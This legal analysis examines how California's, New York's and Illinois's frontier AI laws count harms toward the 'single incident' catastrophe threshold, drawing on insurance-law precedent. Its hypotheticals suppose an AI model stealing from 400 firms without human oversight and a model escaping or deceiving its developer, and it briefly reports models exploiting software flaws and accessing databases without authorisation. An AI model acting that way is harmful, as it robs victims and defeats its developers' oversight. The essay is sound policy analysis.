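# What counts as a "single incident": adding up related harms in AI catastrophe laws

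## Why the number of incidents matters

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on the most capable AI models, and all three laws center on "catastrophic risk". The definition of that term sets the threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or property damage and loss above $1 billion, "arising from a single incident". None of the three laws defines a single incident. A chemical weapon attack that kills 60 people in a railway station is clearly one incident, but when harm comes in many small pieces, someone has to decide which pieces to add together.

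Suppose an attacker gives an AI model a list of 400 companies to break into and steal from, then leaves it to work alone. Over three months, the model takes about $3 million from each company, or $1.2 billion in total. Whether these thefts pass the $1 billion threshold depends on how they are counted. If they are one incident, they pass it. If they are 400 incidents, each one reaches only 0.3% of it. If they are counted by month, there are three incidents of roughly $400 million each, which also fall short.

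The case involves an unsupervised model because the laws cover cyberattacks and thefts by a model only where no human meaningfully oversees them. The $1.2 billion is money taken from the firms. A fall in their share prices would not add to the total, because all three laws exclude lost equity value.

### What the three laws attach to the threshold

California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) has applied since January 1, 2026. New York's governor signed a rewritten version of that state's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate) in March 2026, and it applies from January 1, 2027. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) traces the New York law's definition of catastrophic risk to California's. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also applies from January 1, 2027.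 The state's governor signed it on July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

The laws apply to "frontier developers", which are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose AI model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Large frontier developers, whose revenue including affiliates exceeded $500 million in the previous year, have heavier duties. They must publish a safety framework that explains how they judge whether their models could pose a catastrophic risk and what they do about that risk. They must also summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model, and regularly send the state summaries of any assessments that cover their internal use of their models. Every frontier developer must report "critical safety incidents" to the state, including harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. California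 and Illinois also protect certain employees who warn of a serious danger arising from a catastrophic risk.

The main differences are these:

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; safety frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 |
| Usual deadline for an incident report | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Whistleblower protection in the law | Yes | No | Yes |
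| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

In all three states, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Only the state attorney general can sue for the penalties in the table, and only large developers face them. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws together as a de facto national standard, because developers release their models across the whole country, and calls the three definitions of catastrophic risk virtually identical. A settled reading of "single incident" in one state would therefore carry weight in the others, although no state's courts would have to follow another's.

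For the developer of the model that robbed 400 firms, the number of incidents will usually determine whether it must report to the state. The laws list other kinds of critical safety incident, but those require either death or bodily injury, or a model that deceives its own developer to escape controls. The thefts physically hurt nobody, so unless the model also deceived its developer, a report is mandatory only if the thefts meet the $1 billion threshold. The developer has no duty to report them if they are 400 separate incidents, but if they are one incident, it has 15 days to report in California, and a large developer that fails to do so risks a penalty of up to $1 million.

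A million dollars is a small sum for a company with revenue above $500 million, so the number of incidents probably matters more for what officials learn. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) describes the purpose of SB 53 as producing evidence about AI risks that later policy can build on, and notes that models have already exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. If developers are allowed to count every theft separately, officials could miss a series of thefts totalling a billion dollars, or hear of it only from the victims.

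The count also matters before any harm occurs. A large developer has to assess whether its model could pose a catastrophic risk, so it must decide which foreseeable harms to add together. A model that could slowly steal a total of $1 billion from thousands of firms, but never that much in a single theft, poses a catastrophic risk if the thefts count as one incident but not if each counts separately.

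Whether the AI laws treat the harm as one incident or many, the 400 firms would seek compensation under other laws and from their insurers. The AI laws impose duties to disclose and report, and New York and Illinois expressly give private parties no right to sue for breaches.

### Why insurance law has the most to offer

SB 53 has been in force for less than a year and the other two laws have yet to take effect, so courts have had almost no time to interpret the phrase. Insurance lawyers have argued over a very similar one for decades, for reasons Murray (2009) explains in *The Law of Describing Accidents*. Since about 1980 insurers have mostly sold liability cover "per occurrence", which pays up to a fixed sum for each occurrence, however many people claim. The alternative, "per claim" cover, pays up to a fixed sum for each claim brought against the policyholder. Whenever a policyholder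 with per-occurrence cover faces many injuries or losses, the parties have to work out how many occurrences they arose from.

Insurance policies give courts little help in counting occurrences. The standard American business liability policy defines an occurrence as an accident, including "continuous or repeated exposure" to broadly the same harmful conditions. According to Murray, the drafters did not address how to count because they were focused on other questions, such as how to exclude deliberate harm and how to include slow injuries like those from asbestos. The newsletter Coverage Opinions also criticizes the wording as vague and raises the question of whether insurers should add an explanation of how to count. Without one, courts have had to decide case by case.

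They have done so in many kinds of cases. Murray lists defective products, pollution, job discrimination, car accidents, arson, gunshots, food poisoning and police brutality. Harding (2016), in *Conning the Newsletters*, adds bad batches of peanut butter, imported drywall and abuse by clergy. The best-known dispute concerned the World Trade Center, where the owners stood to recover about $3.5 billion if the attacks of September 11, 2001 were one occurrence and over $7 billion if they were two. With sums like these at stake, both sides have had good reason to look for the best argument for their count. No other field of law has so many worked answers to the question that the AI laws leave open.

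A few terms come up throughout this body of law:

- An **occurrence** is the unit by which a policy counts losses.
- The **limit** is the most that the insurer will pay for one occurrence.
- The **deductible** is the part of each occurrence that the policyholder bears before the insurer pays anything. Large companies often have a "self-insured retention" instead, which works in the same way for the purpose of counting.
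- **Aggregation** means adding separate losses together and treating them as one when applying a limit, a deductible or a legal threshold.

Many policies also have an aggregate limit, which caps the total the insurer pays under the policy, however many occurrences there are. Mitchell and Rigney, in *Texas*, give the example of a policy with a limit of $1 million per occurrence and an aggregate limit of $3 million. The insurer pays at most $1 million for one occurrence, $2 million for two, and $3 million for three or more.

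### Ten losses of $2 million

A policyholder suffers ten losses of $2 million each, $20 million in all. Its policy pays up to $5 million per occurrence above the deductible and has no aggregate limit.

With a deductible of $1 million, if the ten $2 million losses are one occurrence, the policyholder bears the first $1 million and the insurer pays its limit of $5 million toward the remaining $19 million. If they are ten occurrences, the policyholder bears $1 million of each loss and the insurer pays the other $1 million, which is within the limit, for a total of $10 million. With this deductible, the policyholder wants ten occurrences and the insurer wants one.

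If the deductible rises to $2 million and nothing else changes, one occurrence leaves $18 million above the deductible, and the insurer again pays $5 million. With ten occurrences, no single loss exceeds the deductible, so the insurer pays nothing. This reverses the earlier result, because the insurer is now better off with ten occurrences and the policyholder with one.

With a deductible of D million dollars (up to 2), the insurer pays $5 million if the losses count as one occurrence and 10 × (2 − D) million dollars if they count as ten. The two amounts are equal when D is 1.5.

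| Deductible per occurrence | Insurer pays if one occurrence | Insurer pays if ten occurrences | Count the policyholder wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5 million | $5 million | $15 million | Ten |
| $1 million | $5 million | $10 million | Ten |
| $1.5 million | $5 million | $5 million | Indifferent |
| $2 million | $5 million | $0 | One |

The limit matters as much as the deductible. If the deductible stays at $1 million but the limit rises to $25 million, the insurer pays $19 million for one occurrence and still pays $10 million for ten, so it now argues for ten. Murray states the general point that when the total loss stays within the limit for one occurrence, a higher count can only help the insurer, because each extra occurrence brings another deductible. An aggregate limit can remove the dispute. If the original policy, with its $1 million deductible, had carried an aggregate limit of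 $5 million, the insurer would have paid $5 million whether there was one occurrence or ten.

The same arithmetic appears in real insurance disputes. In one, a programming error let a customer's drivers take more fuel than the 75 gallons the seller charged for, and some of them exploited it for a year. The seller's property policy had a deductible of $1,000 per occurrence, and no single theft exceeded that amount. The seller argued that the thefts were one occurrence, and its insurer argued that they were many. Carlton Fields' *Eleventh Circuit Finds Fuel Thefts Separated by Time and Space Constitute Separate* reports that the federal appeals court sided with the insurer, so the seller recovered nothing. Like the 400 thefts, this case involved many small takings by a common means that added up to a large total. After a school shooting in Oxford, Michigan, it was the policyholder who wanted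 many occurrences. Law360's *Mich. Ruling Offers View On 'Occurrence' Coverage Definition* puts the maximum coverage under that count at $55 million, or $5 million for each of 11 victims.

Policyholders can also benefit from a low count. Meritage Homes, a housebuilder, faced more than 1,300 claims over defective stucco in Texas and Florida, and would have had to pay a separate retention for each occurrence. In 2025 a federal court in Texas held that all the claims were one occurrence. Mitchell and Rigney stress that the result depended on a special clause in the policies, which grouped losses from related acts or causes, and that an earlier Texas decision on very similar claims had treated each house as a separate occurrence.

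An insurer may argue for so many occurrences that its policy would never pay. DuPont spent nearly $240 million on claims over a resin it made for plumbing systems that leaked. It had to bear $50 million per occurrence before its upper layers of insurance began to pay. One insurer, Stonewall, argued that each of some 469,000 properties was a separate occurrence. Harding notes that DuPont would then have had to spend about $23.45 trillion before it could collect anything. The Delaware Supreme Court found a single occurrence in 2010, partly because Stonewall's reading would have made the insurance worthless.

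Because their interests shift in this way, insurers do not consistently support one theory. An insurer in an upper layer, which pays only after the policies beneath it run out, may want a high count so that the loss never reaches its layer. In the next case, the same company may have issued the bottom policy and regret the precedent. Harding advises insurers to consider that next case before choosing an argument, and Murray observes that both insurers and policyholders often contradict their earlier positions.

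One advantage of borrowing from these insurance cases is that they do not consistently favor a broad or a narrow idea of an occurrence, since neither insurers nor policyholders always gain from either. But a ruling that many losses were "one occurrence" may depend heavily on the deductible in that particular policy, as the DuPont decision explicitly did. Murray complains that the prevailing approach lets judges pick the count that gives the outcome they prefer.

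Under the AI laws, the parties' interests in a high or low count are more stable, but they can also reverse. A developer whose model has caused many small losses will want a high count, which keeps each incident below the threshold. But suppose a large developer's model carries out three waves of theft, each worth $1.2 billion, and the developer reports none of them. Each wave passes the threshold on its own. If each missed report is a separate violation, the highest total penalty in New York is $1 million for one incident and $7 million for three, so the developer's lawyers would argue that the three waves were one incident.

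## What the AI statutes say and leave unsaid

California's definition of catastrophic risk is one long sentence, and nearly every part of it affects the count. In the enacted text of SB 53, which AGORA reproduces, a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model will "materially contribute" to harm above the threshold. The harm must arise from a single incident that involves a frontier model doing one of these things:

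- (A) giving expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- (B) carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- (C) evading the control of its developer or user.

An incident can meet the threshold through casualties or through property damage, but the law does not combine the two. It does add deaths and serious injuries together, so 30 deaths and 21 serious injuries are enough. An attack that kills 40 people and destroys $900 million of property does not meet the threshold. Property can be "tangible or intangible", so stolen trade secrets could count toward the $1 billion if someone can put a price on them. The Act does not define "serious injury" or "cyberattack" either.

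"Single" describes the incident, so the harm can be spread across many places and times. Suppose a model helps someone release a pathogen at an airport, and people die in 30 countries over the next year. All the deaths arise from one release. Likewise, if a model releases a computer worm once and the worm copies itself from firm to firm, all the harm arises from that release. It is unclear whether harms belong to a single incident when the model, or the people using it, act repeatedly.

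For those cases, the answer may depend on which of the three behaviors is involved. Evading control is a condition that can last for weeks. If a model escapes its developer's control and then robs 400 firms, the escape could naturally count as the single incident, and every loss arises from it. But in the earlier example of 400 thefts, the model followed its user's instructions, so the state would probably have to rely on (B), which can be read either way. "Engaging in conduct" can describe months of activity, but the conduct has to be "a cyberattack" or "the crime of" theft, which seems to describe one act at a time.

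The rest of the Act contains a few weak hints about what counts as one incident. A report of a critical safety incident must include the incident's date, which suits a one-day event better than a three-month one, although a long incident also has a starting date. A developer must report incidents "pertaining to one or more of its frontier models", so one incident can involve several models. The drafters also used "incident" in two senses. One kind of critical safety incident is "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk", so the incident is the harm itself, but in the definition of catastrophic risk, the harm arises from the incident. The courts' usual presumption that a word keeps one meaning throughout a law is therefore little help here.

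The New York and Illinois definitions are virtually identical to California's, so differences in how the states count related harms are more likely to come from each state's general rules for interpreting statutes.

### Do the deaths have to come from a single incident?

The sentence is grammatically ambiguous. The words "arising from a single incident" come after both the 50 people and the $1 billion in property damage, with no comma before them, so they could apply to both kinds of harm or only to the property damage.

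Suppose 20 people who have never met each use the same model to make a chemical weapon, and each kills three people. If the words "single incident" apply only to property damage, the 60 deaths pass the threshold regardless of how many incidents there were. If the words also apply to deaths, the 60 count together only if the 20 attacks are one incident.

The argument for the property-only reading is the last-antecedent rule, under which a qualifying phrase normally applies only to the item just before it. The California Supreme Court applied this rule in *White v. County of Sacramento* (1982) to a state law that let police officers appeal a list of measures ending with "transfer for purposes of punishment". The court held that "for purposes of punishment" applied only to transfers, so an officer could appeal a demotion or a pay cut whatever its purpose. It also noted that a comma before the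 qualifying phrase can indicate that the phrase applies to the whole list, but SB 53 has no such comma.

The opposing argument relies on the series-qualifier rule, under which a phrase at the end of a list normally applies to every item if it makes equal sense with each. *White* recognizes this as an exception, and the US Supreme Court relied on the rule in *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021), a case about automatic telephone dialing, although the law in that case, unlike SB 53, had a comma before the final phrase. Deaths can arise from a single incident just as property damage can, so SB 53 fits the rule.

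Neither rule settles whether the incident wording applies to deaths and injuries as well as property damage, but the structure of the sentence makes it nearly certain that it does. The list of three behaviors is attached to the word "incident", so if the incident wording applied only to property damage, the list would too. It is hard to believe that anyone intended the results. A model that contributed to 51 deaths through years of bad advice about drug doses would pose a catastrophic risk, provided someone could have foreseen it, and murder, assault and nuclear weapons would be on a list that concerned only property damage.

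The legislature's documents also support applying "single incident" to both the casualties and the property damage. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on September 11, 2025, lists the two in separate bullet points, followed by the sentence "Such harm must arise from a single incident". The analysis describes the text that became law, and the committee had it one day before the full Assembly voted, according to the dates in LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

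Summaries by outsiders are less consistent. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the California Legislature's analysis for the Assembly's floor debate, prints a letter of support in which the AI company Anthropic described catastrophic risks as ones that could contribute to "a mass casualty incident or substantial monetary damages". That phrasing applies "incident" to the casualties but not to the monetary damages. AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* has a comma between the casualties and the property damage, which suggests that the incident requirement applies to the damage but not to the casualties. Neither writer was trying to resolve the ambiguity, and a court would give both summaries little weight.

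A court would very probably require a single incident for deaths and injuries as well as for property damage, so the 20 poisoners would have to be connected in some way before anyone could add up their victims.

### Can "a single incident" include several incidents?

All three states have a general rule that could support adding incidents together. California's Business and Professions Code, which contains the main part of SB 53, provides that the singular includes the plural. New York's General Construction Law has the same rule. The Illinois Statute on Statutes is a little weaker, since it provides that singular words "may" extend to several things. A state attorney general could argue that "incident" therefore includes "incidents", and that 400 thefts of $3 million together pass the threshold.

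The argument probably fails because of the word "single". Each state's rule gives way when the context or the legislature's evident purpose points to a different meaning. The plural reading would be reasonable if the drafters had written "an incident". But they added "single", which usually rules out the plural, and courts avoid readings that give a word no effect. The argument is even weaker in Illinois, where the rule is softer.

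The rule is more useful for the other nouns in the definition. "A cyberattack" and "a frontier model" are also singular, but neither has "single" in front of it. Under the general rule, "a cyberattack" can include several cyberattacks, so a single incident could consist of many of them. This answers the objection that one incident can never contain more than one attack, but it does not prove that the 400 thefts were one incident. The argument then shifts to what connects the attacks. A developer's lawyer would reply that the drafters wrote "one or more" models in the reporting duty, so they knew how to include the plural when they wanted to. That reply is not very strong, since the general rule is meant to spare drafters from doing this every time.

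### Wider wording that legislators dropped

California legislators considered wider wording than "single incident" more than once. Scott Wiener, the state senator who introduced SB 53, had earlier introduced SB 1047, which would have required developers to take precautions against "critical harm". As amended on June 5, 2024, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models that could enable at least $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, "via a single incident or multiple related incidents". The version that the legislature passed in August 2024, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, referred instead to a "cyberattack or series of cyberattacks".

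SB 53 has neither phrase. Its drafters knew the earlier bill, SB 1047, and the Assembly committee wrote that SB 53 draws inspiration from it. A developer could argue that the drafters left out related incidents on purpose. But California courts have generally given little weight to bills that never became law, and SB 1047 required safety precautions, while SB 53 mostly requires disclosure. SB 1047's wording on the number of incidents also appeared only in the part about cyberattacks. In the June 2024 text, the parts about weapons and about crimes committed autonomously by a model had no such wording, and it would be unreasonable to conclude from this that damage under those parts had to come from one incident.

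The drafting history of SB 53 is much better evidence. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) describes the bill's version of March 27, 2025, which protected whistleblowers who warned of a "critical risk". That meant a risk of death or serious injury to more than 100 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, through such means as a weapon or a cyberattack. The definition did not mention incidents, so read literally, it would have let someone add up harm over a model's whole life. For a widely used model, even very rare harm could then pass the threshold. If a model with a billion users contributed to a serious injury for one user in five million, the total would be 200 people.

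By July 8, the bill had a loose limit of this kind, requiring the harm to arise from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", according to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a July 16 hearing. The September 5 text, which became law, has only "single incident".

| Text | Threshold | Words about counting |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, June 5, 2024 (cyberattacks only) | $500 million | "a single incident or multiple related incidents" |
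| SB 1047 as passed, August 2024 (cyberattacks only) | Mass casualties or $500 million | "cyberattack or series of cyberattacks" |
| SB 53, March 27, 2025 | More than 100 people or $1 billion | None |
| SB 53, July 8, 2025 | More than 100 people or $1 billion | "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" |
| SB 53, September 5, 2025, as enacted | More than 50 people or $1 billion | "single incident" |

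The July wording would almost certainly have covered the 400 thefts. One attacker gave one model one list of targets, which is a very clear example of a single scheme. Under the enacted wording, the developer can point out that legislators removed the words that would have covered the thefts. California courts have treated such deletions as strong evidence against reading the missing words back into a law. The July text also suggests that the drafters saw an incident as narrower than a scheme or a course of conduct, since otherwise they had no reason to list all three.

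Nobody seems to have recorded why the words "scheme, or course of conduct" were removed. The September committee analysis says that amendments had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns", and its list of changes includes "narrowing and refining various definitions". This is consistent with a deliberate cut, but the list does not mention the missing words, and the drafters were rewriting that sentence anyway. In July the sentence ended with a reference to a "dangerous capability", which was defined separately, and by September they had moved the contents of that definition into the sentence. This did not require them to remove the missing words, but a drafter trying to shorten a long sentence might have done so without much thought.

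The date of the cut is also uncertain. LegiScan lists amendments on July 17, September 2 and September 5. September is more likely, because the July committee's summary of the changes it wanted covers audits, revenue thresholds and several other matters but not the counting words. The casualty threshold fell from 100 people to 50 over the same period, and the California Legislature's floor analysis of the September 2 text already gives the lower figure. The lower number may have been traded for a stricter unit, but this is a guess, and the September list of amendments does not single out either change.

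If the words "course of conduct" were cut deliberately, it is hard to argue that a common plan alone turns separate attacks into one incident. The cut does much less to weaken the argument that attacks launched together, by the same means and within a few hours, are one incident in the ordinary sense of the word. That argument would cover an attack that shuts down 30 hospitals in one night, and it doesn't depend on the deleted words.

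The state's best reply rests on the law's purpose. In the Act's opening findings, legislators wrote that incident reports let the government respond when models develop advanced capabilities that may threaten the public. A model that can rob 400 firms without supervision has such a capability, whether it takes the money in one night or over three months. On the other hand, the Assembly committee called SB 53 a "very light-touch" bill that was much narrower than SB 1047. In July, when the bill still had the wider wording, the committee had already written that the high threshold would cover only the most dire situations. On balance, the text and its history favor the developer in the case of the 400 thefts, but a court could disagree.

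The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 set a threshold for "critical harm" of 100 people or $1 billion and did not mention a single incident. The 2026 rewrite replaced that definition with one based on California's, so New York legislators went directly from no single-incident limit to the narrow one. A New York court could consider California's deletion because the wording came from there, but the deletion is direct evidence only of what California's legislators intended.

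### Predicting harm and reporting it

The phrase "single incident" applies both to assessing risks in advance and to reporting harm afterwards. In its assessments, a large developer can largely choose how to count. SB 53 requires each large developer to explain in its safety framework how it defines the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities, which may have several tiers. A cautious developer could write that it treats all attacks under one plan as a single incident. It would then have to follow that rule, because the Act requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish. The rule would not bind a court interpreting the reporting duty, but the developer would find it awkward to argue in court for a narrower count than its own framework uses.

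Reporting is harder because the harm may build up slowly. If the 400 thefts are one incident and occur at a steady pace over three months, the total passes $1 billion with the 334th theft, on about day 76. In California, a developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it. To discover this one, the developer has to learn of several hundred thefts from different victims, work out that the same model committed them and add up the losses. Before the final vote, three business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, objected that developers may not know all the facts within 15 days. Their objection is strongest for harm of this kind. The Act partly addresses it by letting a developer amend a report when it learns more.

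The reporting duty also incorporates the word "foreseeable" from the definition of catastrophic risk. A developer that counted every theft separately in its assessment might have concluded that its model posed no catastrophic risk, and after the thefts it could argue that no such risk had materialized. That argument works only if counting the thefts separately was correct. If it was a mistake, the developer would still have to report the harm, because the definition covers foreseeable risks even if the developer overlooked them.

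The definition is less clear about an attack that could have passed the threshold but did not. Suppose a model helps someone put a chemical weapon in a subway, where it could easily have killed hundreds, and 12 people die. The attack carried a catastrophic risk and caused some harm, but the more natural reading is that the risk does not materialize until more than 50 people are killed or seriously hurt, because that is the outcome the definition describes. The September amendments somewhat support this reading, since they limited several kinds of critical safety incident to events that actually cause harm.

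New York's 2025 text avoided much of this difficulty. It made certain events reportable if they gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", as the San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* reported. A spokesman for the bill's Senate sponsor, Andrew Gounardes, told the newspaper that this would include actual critical harm and could include events that had not yet led to any. Under such a rule, a developer might have had to report the first few thefts without waiting for the losses to reach a total or deciding how many incidents there were. The rewritten New York law has the same gap as California's for thefts that hurt nobody and involve no deception of the developer.

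SB 53 does not expressly assign any California agency to explain what a single incident is. The Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, may adopt regulations that let developers follow an equivalent federal reporting standard instead. The Department of Technology must recommend updates each year to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". An earlier version of the bill would have let the attorney general issue regulations, but only on which developers the law should cover.

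Developers may be the first to interpret "single incident." Each report must explain why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, so a developer that reports a series of attacks as one catastrophe will have to explain why it added them together. The public will see little of this reasoning, because the reports are exempt from California's public records law and the state will publish only an anonymized yearly summary, starting in 2027. If a developer's way of counting leaves it with nothing to report, the Act does not require it to tell the state how it counted.

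## Counting by cause, by effect or by unfortunate event

A developer that has to explain its count, or a court that reviews it, could borrow from three tests that American judges use to count occurrences. Chief Judge Conway (1959), in *Johnson Corp. v. Indem. Ins. Co*, compared them when New York's highest court first had to choose:

- The **cause test** counts the causes of the harm. If one cause produced all the injuries without interruption, there is one occurrence, however many victims there are.
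- The **effect test** counts the injuries or losses. Each person who suffers a loss has suffered a separate occurrence.
- The **unfortunate-event test** counts misfortunes as an ordinary person would. New York courts now ask whether the incidents were close in time, close in place and part of one unbroken chain of causes.

Most states use the cause test, New York uses the unfortunate-event test, and few courts use the effect test. Under any of them, a court takes roughly the same steps:

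1. It reads the policy's own definition. If the policy says how to group losses, the court follows it.
2. If the policy leaves the question open, the court applies the test that its state has adopted, or chooses one.
3. It identifies the cause, injury or event that the test tells it to count.
4. Under the cause and unfortunate-event tests, it asks whether anything broke the chain between one injury and the next.

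If two readings still seem reasonable at the end, many courts pick the one that favors the policyholder, because the insurer wrote the contract.

### Twelve people hurt by three rockets

An events company hires a freelance fireworks operator without checking his training. At a show in May, he launches a rocket carelessly and injures four spectators. A minute later he does the same with another rocket and injures three more. The next weekend, in another town, a third rocket injures five. All 12 victims sue the company for failing to check his training, and the company owes each of them $500,000. Its insurance policy pays up to $1 million per occurrence, with no deductible and no aggregate limit.

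| Test | What the court counts | Occurrences | Insurer pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause test, looking at the company's negligence | One failure to check | 1 | $1 million |
| Unfortunate-event test | Two shows | Probably 2 | $2 million |
| Cause test, looking at the last act before the injury | Three launches | 3 | $3 million |
| Effect test | Twelve injured people | 12 | $6 million |

The count under the unfortunate-event test is uncertain because a court might find three events, since the first rocket didn't make the second one go wrong. The cause test appears twice because courts disagree about which cause to count.

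The effect test is the easiest to apply because it only requires counting victims. Conway traced it to an 1891 English decision about a tram accident that injured several passengers. The judges reasoned that a liability policy protects against claims for injuries, so "accident" should mean an accident to any one claimant. The main objection is that a shared cause makes no difference under this test. Conway cited a 1955 federal case in which a truck hit a freight train and damaged 16 cars, leading to claims of $30,000 under a policy that paid $5,000 per accident. The court found one accident, partly because an insurer that prices a policy by its limit cannot also accept liability that grows with every claimant.

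The effect test would not work for the AI laws, because if each victim were a separate incident, no single incident could meet a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

### Which cause counts?

The cause test is simple to apply when a single failure causes every injury. InsureReinsure, an insurance law blog, reports that an Illinois court counted a porch collapse with many victims as one occurrence because every injury came from the collapse. The test also fits the usual wording of policies, which set a limit for all injuries "arising out of" an occurrence, which implies that one occurrence can injure many people. The test is much harder to apply when the policyholder's carelessness lets someone else do the harm.

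In 1997 George Koikos rented out his Florida restaurant for a fraternity's graduation party. Two men the hosts had turned away came back, a fight broke out, and one of the men fired two nearly simultaneous rounds. Five guests were hurt. Two of them, each hit by a single bullet, sued Koikos for failing to provide security. His policy paid up to $500,000 per occurrence and $1 million a year. The insurer argued that there was one occurrence because the cause was Koikos's negligence, while Koikos argued that there were two because the cause was the gunshots.

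In *Koikos v. Travelers Insurance Company*, Pariente (2003) wrote for a five-to-two majority of the Florida Supreme Court, which agreed with Koikos. She held that the occurrence was the "immediate injury-producing act", so the shooting of each victim was a separate occurrence. Koikos's negligence was only the reason the victims could sue him. The insurer cited the standard words about "continuous or repeated exposure" to harmful conditions, but Pariente replied that insurers added those words to widen coverage for slow injuries, and that if the victims were exposed to anything, it was bullets. She also refused to group the shots by how close together they were in time, because a court would have to pick an arbitrary number of minutes.

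Pariente insisted that this was still the cause test. If one bullet had hit both men, there would probably have been one occurrence under her approach but two under the effect test. The two tests give the same number when every bullet hits one person. Justice Wells dissented, arguing that the majority was really counting victims or shots. He wrote that if a gunman kept squeezing the trigger of an automatic weapon and hit 100 people, there would plainly be one occurrence.

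Pennsylvania's highest court took the opposite view of which cause counts. In 2000 Richard Baumhammers shot six people at several places within two hours, killing five. The survivor and the victims' families sued his parents, alleging that they had failed to take his gun away, get him adequate treatment or warn the authorities. In *Donegal Mutual Insurance Company v. Baumhammers*, the court applied the cause test but expressly rejected the Florida approach. It looked at the conduct that made the policyholders liable, and found one occurrence because the parents' alleged negligence was a single course of conduct. The insurer's limit was therefore $300,000, rather than the $1.8 million that would have applied to six occurrences.

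Under the same test, the Florida court found two occurrences in shots fired almost together in one lobby, while the Pennsylvania court found one in killings across several towns over two hours. The results differed because the Florida court counted the attacker's acts and the Pennsylvania court counted the policyholder's failure to act. The distance between the attacks did not matter.

Lawyers still disagree about what *Koikos* decided. After the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, which killed 17 people, victims filed 60 lawsuits accusing the county sheriff of failing to secure the school. The sheriff's policy defined an occurrence in the same words as Koikos's, but this time the policyholder wanted a low count, because he had to pay the first $500,000 of each occurrence. The insurer argued that every gunshot that injured someone was an occurrence. In *Sheriff of Broward County v.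 Evanston Insurance Company*, Hull (2025), writing for a federal appeals court, held that the whole shooting was one occurrence. *Koikos* was "no model of clarity", but Hull read it as finding the definition ambiguous and choosing the count that helped the policyholder. Coverage Opinions, whose author teaches the case at Temple Law School, reads *Koikos* as requiring the sheriff to pay the $500,000 separately for each victim.

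Hull also describes two Florida Supreme Court decisions from 2020 on a law that caps what the state pays per "incident or occurrence". The court counted the shooting in the first case as a single incident and did the same for the Parkland shooting in the second. In the first case, a lower court had resolved any doubt in the state's favor because Florida reads exceptions to its immunity from lawsuits narrowly. These decisions are closer to the AI laws than *Koikos* is, since they interpret a statute that uses the word "incident". But each concerned one shooting, not a series of attacks over several months.

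### When a plan joins separate acts

Another possible cause is the wrongdoers' plan, which comes between the policyholder's negligence and the last act before the harm. The leading California case began with thefts from EOTT Energy, which lost about 2.5 million gallons of diesel in 11 months. Tanker drivers with cards for its pumps took part of a load, disconnected the meter, filled up for free and reconnected it. They did this 653 times. The fuel was worth $1.5 million, or about $2,300 per theft, and EOTT's property policy had a deductible of $100,000 per occurrence. The loss above the deductible was $1.4 million if the thefts were one occurrence and zero if they were 653.

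The trial court counted 653 occurrences and said that a common plan would make no difference. Croskey (1996), writing for a California appeals court in *Eott Energy Corp. v. Storebrand International Insurance*, reversed that ruling. The policy did not define "occurrence" for property losses, and Croskey thought a policyholder could reasonably expect claims with "the same cause or a related cause" to count as one loss. EOTT would therefore bear a single deductible if it could prove that there was a systematic and organized scheme to steal its fuel and that the scheme was the proximate cause of the loss, meaning the cause that the law treats as responsible.

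The appeals court left for trial the question of whether the scheme existed, because EOTT had enough evidence to raise it. The insurer's own investigator had reported that the thefts looked organized and that family and business ties linked trucking companies that claimed to be independent. The insurer dismissed this as theorizing. *EOTT* is therefore good authority that a proven plan can make hundreds of thefts one occurrence, but it does not hold that these 653 thefts were one. In *PECO Energy v. Boden* (1995), a federal case that Croskey followed, a jury did find that a trucking company's thefts over six years belonged to one scheme, and the appeals court upheld the finding of a single occurrence.

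Separate acts do not count as one occurrence just because the same person committed them. In *B.H.D., Inc. v. Nippon Ins. Co* (Epstein 1996), a person posing as a customer stole jewelry from a shop on many visits over three months. A different panel of California appeals judges counted each theft separately, mainly because the policy applied its $10,000 deductible to each loss "separately occurring", but also because there was no evidence of an overall plan. Later, a litigant who had lost several cases set fire to four courthouses in one California county, three of them within about an hour. A federal appeals court counted four occurrences, again relying partly on the policy's wording.

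A shared opportunity is an even weaker link. *Port Consolidated, Inc. v. International Insurance Company of Hannover, PLC* concerned the drivers who exploited a programming error at a Florida fuel seller's pumps. Lagoa (2020) followed *Koikos* and treated each theft as an occurrence because each was distinct in time and place. The policy treated a "series of related unauthorized uses" as one occurrence only in a separate section about access cards. The opinion describes no plan among the drivers, so the seller might have lost under *EOTT* too. This time Florida's focus on the last act hurt the policyholder, which makes it harder to explain *Koikos* purely as a rule for resolving doubts in the policyholder's favor.

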